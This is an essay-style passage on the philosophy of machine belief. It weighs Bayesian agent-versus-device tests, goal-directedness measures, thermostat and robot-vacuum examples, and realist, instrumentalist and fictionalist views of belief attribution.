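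An attribution of belief has to be judged against other descriptions of the same machine. It compares well if it is shorter than they are, still works when circumstances change, and explains the machine's errors as the results of false beliefs.

### Agent or device

Orseau and colleagues turned this competition into a calculation. To describe something as a device, an observer states how it responds to each input. To describe it as an agent, the observer states its goal and works out what it would do to reach it. The observer starts with even odds between the two kinds of description, then calculates how probable each makes the movements that actually occurred. If their probability is D on the device description and A on the agent description, Bayes' rule gives

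probability that it is an agent = A / (A + D).

A and D are weighted averages, since there are many possible agents and many possible devices.

In the test world, a triangle could move up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to its own last move and to what was in the next cell. This gives 24 possible situations with four possible responses to each, so there are about 280 trillion different devices. An agent wanted one of the four balloons and took a shortest route to it, except for some proportion of mistakes. Orseau and colleagues report the logarithms of the probabilities, which the table shows as approximate odds.

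| Path of the triangle | Better description | Odds in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Follows the walls | Device | At least 30 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns back for another | Agent | 700 trillion to 1 |
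| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

These results mostly match what people would say. The rule "turn when there is a wall in front" describes the triangle that follows the walls better than saying it wants to avoid them. Because the experimenters could choose the triangle's path, the test shows whether the calculation agrees with common sense, not whether it can be used to discover real agents.

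The odds also depend on which agents and devices the observer considers. The triangle that turned back looks like an agent only if agents can change their goals. If every agent has to keep the same goal throughout, the odds favor the device description of the same path by about a trillion to 1. Favorable odds also mean little if both descriptions are poor. Treating all four moves as equally likely makes the random path about 20 times more probable than the device description does.

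Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on a "knife edge", because "heat if the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. The second description gives the thermostat a goal but no belief. The agents in the balloon world have no false beliefs, since the calculation assumes that they know where everything is. High odds for an agent therefore show that a goal helps to predict the triangle's movements, but not that we need to mention its beliefs as well as the balloons' locations.

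To test for belief, we need a case in which the belief is false. Suppose someone has moved the pills from the drawer to a cupboard, and the pill-fetching robot must choose among four directions at each junction. Suppose it chooses the direction that suits its beliefs 90 per cent of the time and each of the others about 3.3 per cent of the time. If the robot heads for the drawer, each choice is 27 times as probable if it believes the pills are there than if it knows they are in the cupboard. After three junctions, the odds are nearly 20,000 to 1 that it has the false belief. The general version of Orseau and colleagues' method could make this comparison, because it allows agents to be uncertain or mistaken about their environment.

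### Newer measures of goals

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better we can predict a system by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by supposing that it chooses at random. In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction based on that goal gives it a score of

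0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19.

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. The score is zero if the mouse's choices make no difference to whether it gets the cheese.

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in a small grid world where wind sometimes blew the agent towards a cliff. Scores fell as the agent made more random moves. They also fell for perfect agents when the goal became easier to reach, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that an agent is aiming for it.

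A thermostat that always gives the better of two commands for keeping the room at the right temperature scores 0.69 per decision on this measure, the same as the perfect mouse. A thermostat with crossed wires can score the same, because the measure scores the worst possible performance as highly as the best. Beating random choice is much easier than beating a good device description, so a high score gives little reason to attribute beliefs.

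Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It may be unclear whether a mouse wants a particular piece of cheese or any piece, and whether it would still go there if it could only eat the cheese tomorrow. If the maze has no cheese, a mouse looking for cheese may be indistinguishable from one wandering at random. They conclude that a score only indicates how well a formal model fits the system. That seems right, but the fit can still be objective, because once an observer has specified two descriptions, her opinion doesn't affect which one predicts the mouse better.

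Another difficulty is that an agent may fail because it lacks an ability, not the goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore compares an agent's performance with the best it could do by fully using its capabilities. An agent that is bad at measuring blocks may build a tower far shorter than the tallest possible and still get the top score for goal-directedness. We could make the same allowance for false beliefs, since a robot that goes to the wrong drawer may be doing its best with the information it has.

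To make this allowance, we need to know what information the agent has. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that moved through grids it received as text. When it needed a key to open a door, it always fetched the key and reached its goal. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. From these moves alone, we can't tell whether it took the key to be useful or just tended to approach keys.

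Arghal and colleagues also trained probes to recover the model's position and goal from its internal activity. They found a coarse map of the grid, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. A move that is wrong on the real grid may therefore be right on the model's map, as we would expect if a false belief explained the error.

### The thermostat and the robot with a map

An engineer can predict every command a thermostat gives from its switching rule, even when someone holds a candle under the sensor. If we say the thermostat falsely believes the room is too hot, we make the same prediction in different words.

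No such rule works for a robot vacuum that keeps a map and changes tasks. At the same spot, with the same sensor readings, it may turn left to clean the alcove or right to reach its charger, and its route also depends on obstacles it detected yesterday. If we say that it takes the patch by the window to be blocked, we can predict what it will do in each task, and explain why it still goes around the patch after someone has moved the armchair that was there. We can also predict that it will avoid the patch if the manufacturer adds a program for patrolling the flat at night.

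An engineer could make all these predictions by saying that the vacuum plans its routes around any square marked as blocked on its map. This explanation is compatible with attributing a belief to the vacuum, because it identifies the inner state that a functionalist or representationalist would call the belief. By contrast, once we know the thermostat's switching rule, attributing a separate belief to it explains nothing more.

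Predictions about new situations can fail even when we know exactly how a system has behaved so far. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. The system knows precisely how well each works for ordinary patients. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two models of the disease could make the same predictions for every ordinary patient but different predictions for these new ones. The success rates below follow from the paper's equations.

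| Patients and model | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, either model | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

The system will choose B for the new patients if it has internalised the first model, and A if it has internalised the second. We can't tell from its past choices which model it has.

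Sometimes its behaviour is enough. Let b be the proportion of ordinary patients on B who already have the relevant blood pressure and recover, and let a be the proportion on A who have it and do not recover. If the system's model is accurate for ordinary patients, it must prefer B for the new ones whenever

a + b > 1.

In the example, a is 0.2 and b is 0.4, so we can't predict its choice. If a were 0.6 and b were 0.7, B would have to be better by at least 30 percentage points on any model that fitted the ordinary patients.

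Bellot and colleagues assume that a model of the world guides the system's behaviour, and they define its beliefs as statements that follow from this model. Their result therefore can't show that a machine has beliefs. It does show that to predict what an agent will do in a new situation, we may need to know which causal relations the agent assumes. With a simple robot, an engineer may be able to read these assumptions directly from the program.

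### What usefulness shows

Instrumentalists treat attributions of belief only as tools, and Dennett sometimes wrote like one in the 1970s. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (beim Graben, 2018) quotes his reply to doubts about whether a chess computer really has beliefs. He says that his definition of an intentional system requires only that we can explain and predict the computer's behaviour by attributing beliefs to it, not that it really has them.

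Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) takes a more realist position. A set of data contains a pattern if we can describe the data more briefly than by listing every item. Suppose a picture consists of 900 black and white dots arranged in stripes. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If nine dots are the wrong colour, we can give the rule for the stripes and then list the exceptions. Ten bits can identify any one of the 900 dots, so the exceptions take 90 bits. If 90 dots are wrong, the exceptions alone take 900 bits, so this method is no shorter than listing every dot. Dennett thinks beliefs are real in the way such patterns are. Attributing beliefs to people lets us describe and predict what they do far more briefly than we could by listing their movements, though with some exceptions.

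By this standard, a thermostat's behavior has a real pattern. A day's record of readings and commands might fill pages, but the switching rule fits on one line. This doesn't show that the pattern is one of belief, because the rule is as short as any description that mentions beliefs. A description in terms of belief should be better than the best alternative, not just shorter than the raw data.

People also use such descriptions when they don't need to. Beim Graben discusses tiny nickel balls that physicists floated on water in an alternating magnetic field. The balls formed snakelike chains, and a chain with a plastic bead for a head swam about, picked up loose balls and went faster as it grew. Observers called it hungry and said it was hunting, although the physicists could explain its behavior with the laws of magnetism and fluids. Beim Graben takes this to show that a cleverer observer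 can still adopt the intentional stance. But the way physicists like to talk about the swimmer is no evidence that it believes there is a nickel ball ahead.

Schwitzgebel, who identifies beliefs with patterns of dispositions, is a realist with what he calls a light touch. He accepts everyday categories as real enough even when they do not match scientific ones. In *Unreal Beliefs* (2024), Krzysztof Posłajko disagrees with him about what people mean by "belief." As Schwitzgebel reports his view, the ordinary concept requires stored inner states that cause what we do. If there are no such states, or they do not form a natural kind, the concept is misleading and we should revise it. Posłajko calls himself an anti-realist, but he thinks that beliefs exist and that attributions of belief can be true.

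The difference between them is therefore smaller than the labels suggest, at least for people, but it matters more for machines. Shakey has few of the dispositions of someone who believes that there is a box in the next room, but it has a stored inner state that sends it there. If Posłajko is right about the ordinary concept, Shakey may match this part of it better than people do.

Fictionalists treat talk of belief as a useful fiction. Schwitzgebel counts Adam Toon (*Mind as Metaphor*, 2023) among them. A fictionalist might compare "the robot thinks the pills are in the drawer" to "Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street". Both are correct within a story, and we can make mistakes about either. Fictionalism accounts well for McCarthy's parent, who tells a child that a candle will fool the thermostat. It is less convincing for the robot Shakey. If someone edits Shakey's record of where the box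 is, Shakey drives to a different room, as it should if the record were its belief. A fictionalist has to explain why the fiction so closely matches how the robot works.

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) treats the usefulness of attributing beliefs and goals to a system as evidence that it is an agent, not as what makes it one. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but it isn't what makes them able to. Physicists believe in gravity because it explains so well, and List thinks that if beliefs and goals explain a system's behaviour well, and especially if we can't do without them, we have evidence that the system really is an agent. He adds that this description can be true even if a description of the system's algorithms is also correct, just as a computer can be running a word processor even though we can also describe its circuits.

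This is a good argument against the claim that a machine can't have beliefs because it only follows an algorithm. It is harder to apply to simple agents, because List mainly contrasts beliefs with low-level details. We can explain everything we want to know about the thermostat with its switching rule, without referring to beliefs or to the atoms in the metal strip, so beliefs are not indispensable there. They are closer to being indispensable for the vacuum, because any adequate explanation has to include a state that plays the same role as a belief.

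An instrumentalist might reply that beliefs are indispensable only to observers with limited abilities. The theory behind *Agents and Devices* gives this reply some support. In its most general version, a description of n bits gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter descriptions count for more. But a device description can include a program that works out what an agent would do. Such a description is longer than the agent description by at most the length of that program, however long we watch the machine. Orseau and colleagues suggest also counting the time a description takes to compute, or adjusting the weights to an observer's own knowledge and computing power. They accept that the resulting probability is subjective.

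In "The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology" (2020), Simon McGregor and Ron Chrisley offer a reason that depends less on the observer. They argue that we can sometimes predict what a system will do from the outcome it tends to reach. But causes act locally, so a system can't respond to a fact that has not affected it. An explanation in terms of outcomes therefore needs something like fallible beliefs. In the case of the moved pills, we have to predict the robot's route from where it last detected them, and so would Dennett's Martians. Something in the robot must therefore carry old information, though a single number in memory might be enough.

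### Four marks of a substantive attribution

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini distinguish two views about the link between belief and interpretation. On pure interpretationism, anything we can interpret as having a belief has it. On supplemented interpretationism, being interpretable in this way is enough only if certain background conditions are also met. Four conditions are plausible candidates: the attribution is close to unique, it supports counterfactuals, it identifies a state we could alter to change the behaviour as predicted, and what would make it false does not depend on an observer.

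McCarthy's requirement that all good maps agree gives the strongest support to near-uniqueness. The counting machine fails this test, since its count could be about coins or customers. The vacuum does much better, because a rival interpretation of its map would have to match the position of every wall and obstacle and also make sense of how the vacuum uses the map to clean and recharge. But we shouldn't demand complete uniqueness. McGregor and colleagues expect there generally to be many ways to interpret a given system as an agent, and Dennett accepts that two equally good interpretations of a person might differ with no further fact to decide between them.

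Dispositionalists care most about counterfactuals. The vacuum would have cleaned the patch if it had not taken it to be blocked, and would still have gone round the patch if its battery had been low. The thermostat supports counterfactuals as well, but we can restate all of them in terms of its sensor. A lookup table supports every counterfactual its programmers thought to list, so this condition can't distinguish the table from a machine that calculates its answers.

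Functionalists and representationalists look for a state that we could alter. According to List, a mental state makes the difference to an action if the agent would not have acted that way without the state, and with it would have acted the same way in other similar circumstances. *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (2025) makes the first condition a matter of degree, measuring a belief's necessity by the probability that the agent would have acted differently without it. Suppose the pill-fetching robot goes to the second drawer, but without its belief about the pills would still have gone there half the time to recharge. The belief then has a necessity of 0.5. The full measure also effectively excludes beliefs that an agent is guaranteed to have, so the doorstop's one unchanging belief would explain nothing.

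Even a thermostat has a state we can alter, since bending its metal strip by hand will turn on the heat. The vacuum meets a stricter version of the condition, because one change to its map affects several kinds of behaviour. If an engineer deletes the blocked patch from the map, the vacuum will try to clean there, take a shorter route to its charger and lower its estimate of the power it will use. We would expect all of these changes if the vacuum had stopped believing that the patch was blocked.

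Dretske's and Millikan's theories support requiring an independent standard of error, which Orseau and colleagues' calculation doesn't provide. The triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon wasted 30 of them if it wanted the balloon, but none if it wanted to tour the grid. The charging robot is different because it lowers the value it gives to driving after a wasted trip, whether or not anyone interprets it as mistaken.

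| Machine | Close to unique | Supports counterfactuals | Has a state we can alter | Independent standard of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Yes, but its sensor explains them | Yes, with one effect | For Millikan, not for Dretske |
| Counting machine | No | Only about its count | Yes, the count | No, unless its use provides one |
| Lookup table for coin tosses | No | Yes, for listed histories | Only its place in the list | No, unless its use provides one |
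| Robot vacuum | Nearly, about where it can drive | Yes, across several tasks | Yes, with many effects | For Millikan, probably not for Dretske |
| Charging robot | No, it could be about the lamp or the charger | Yes, for one task | Yes, with one effect | For both |

The vacuum uses its map for many purposes, but engineers decided how it would use the map. The charging robot learned what its lamp was useful for, but it uses this information for only one purpose. There is no obvious obstacle to building a vacuum that also learns from experience how to use its map. Such a vacuum could meet all four conditions to a fair degree without being complicated.

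### What people mean when they say that a robot believes something

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a rectangle. All but one described the shapes as living beings, with motives such as chasing or escaping. Presumably none of them thought the shapes really had beliefs. When people say that a robot thinks the pills are in the drawer, they may not mean it literally either.

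Many studies have examined when people attribute mental states to robots, but according to Datteri (2024), in *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness*, few were designed to find out whether people think those states are real. Participants often choose statements from a list, such as "the robot believes that this is an apple". A realist would choose this statement because she thinks the robot has the belief. A reductionist might choose it because she thinks something non-mental in the robot makes it true, and a fictionalist because it is true in a story. Someone else might accept it only to predict what the robot will do, as people accept a premise for the sake of argument. The number of people who choose the statement therefore doesn't show how many hold each view.

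Datteri quotes Thellman and Ziemke, who know of no evidence that believing a robot's mental states are real affects how well people predict its behavior. If it has no effect, we can't infer from people's successful predictions what they mean when they attribute such states. But Datteri doubts that anyone can attribute a belief without some commitment about what is real. On his account, people with different commitments are attributing different things to the robot.

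Better surveys would help to show what "belief" means, and so whether Schwitzgebel or Posłajko is closer to the ordinary concept, but not which robots have beliefs. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Spatola and colleagues in which participants judged how plausible it was to describe a robot in mental, human or spiritual terms. The robot's program was presumably the same for every participant, but their judgements differed. Among East Asian participants, animistic beliefs increased the tendency to attribute thought to the robot but had no effect on attributions of emotion. Among Western participants it was the other way round.

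Freire and colleagues also discuss ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s whose users credited it with understanding it did not have. People can also underestimate a machine. A nurse may say that the robot "thinks" the pills are in the drawer and mean it only as a figure of speech. Her statement may still be literally true if the robot has a record of where it left the pills, uses that record for several purposes and corrects it when the drawer turns out to be empty.
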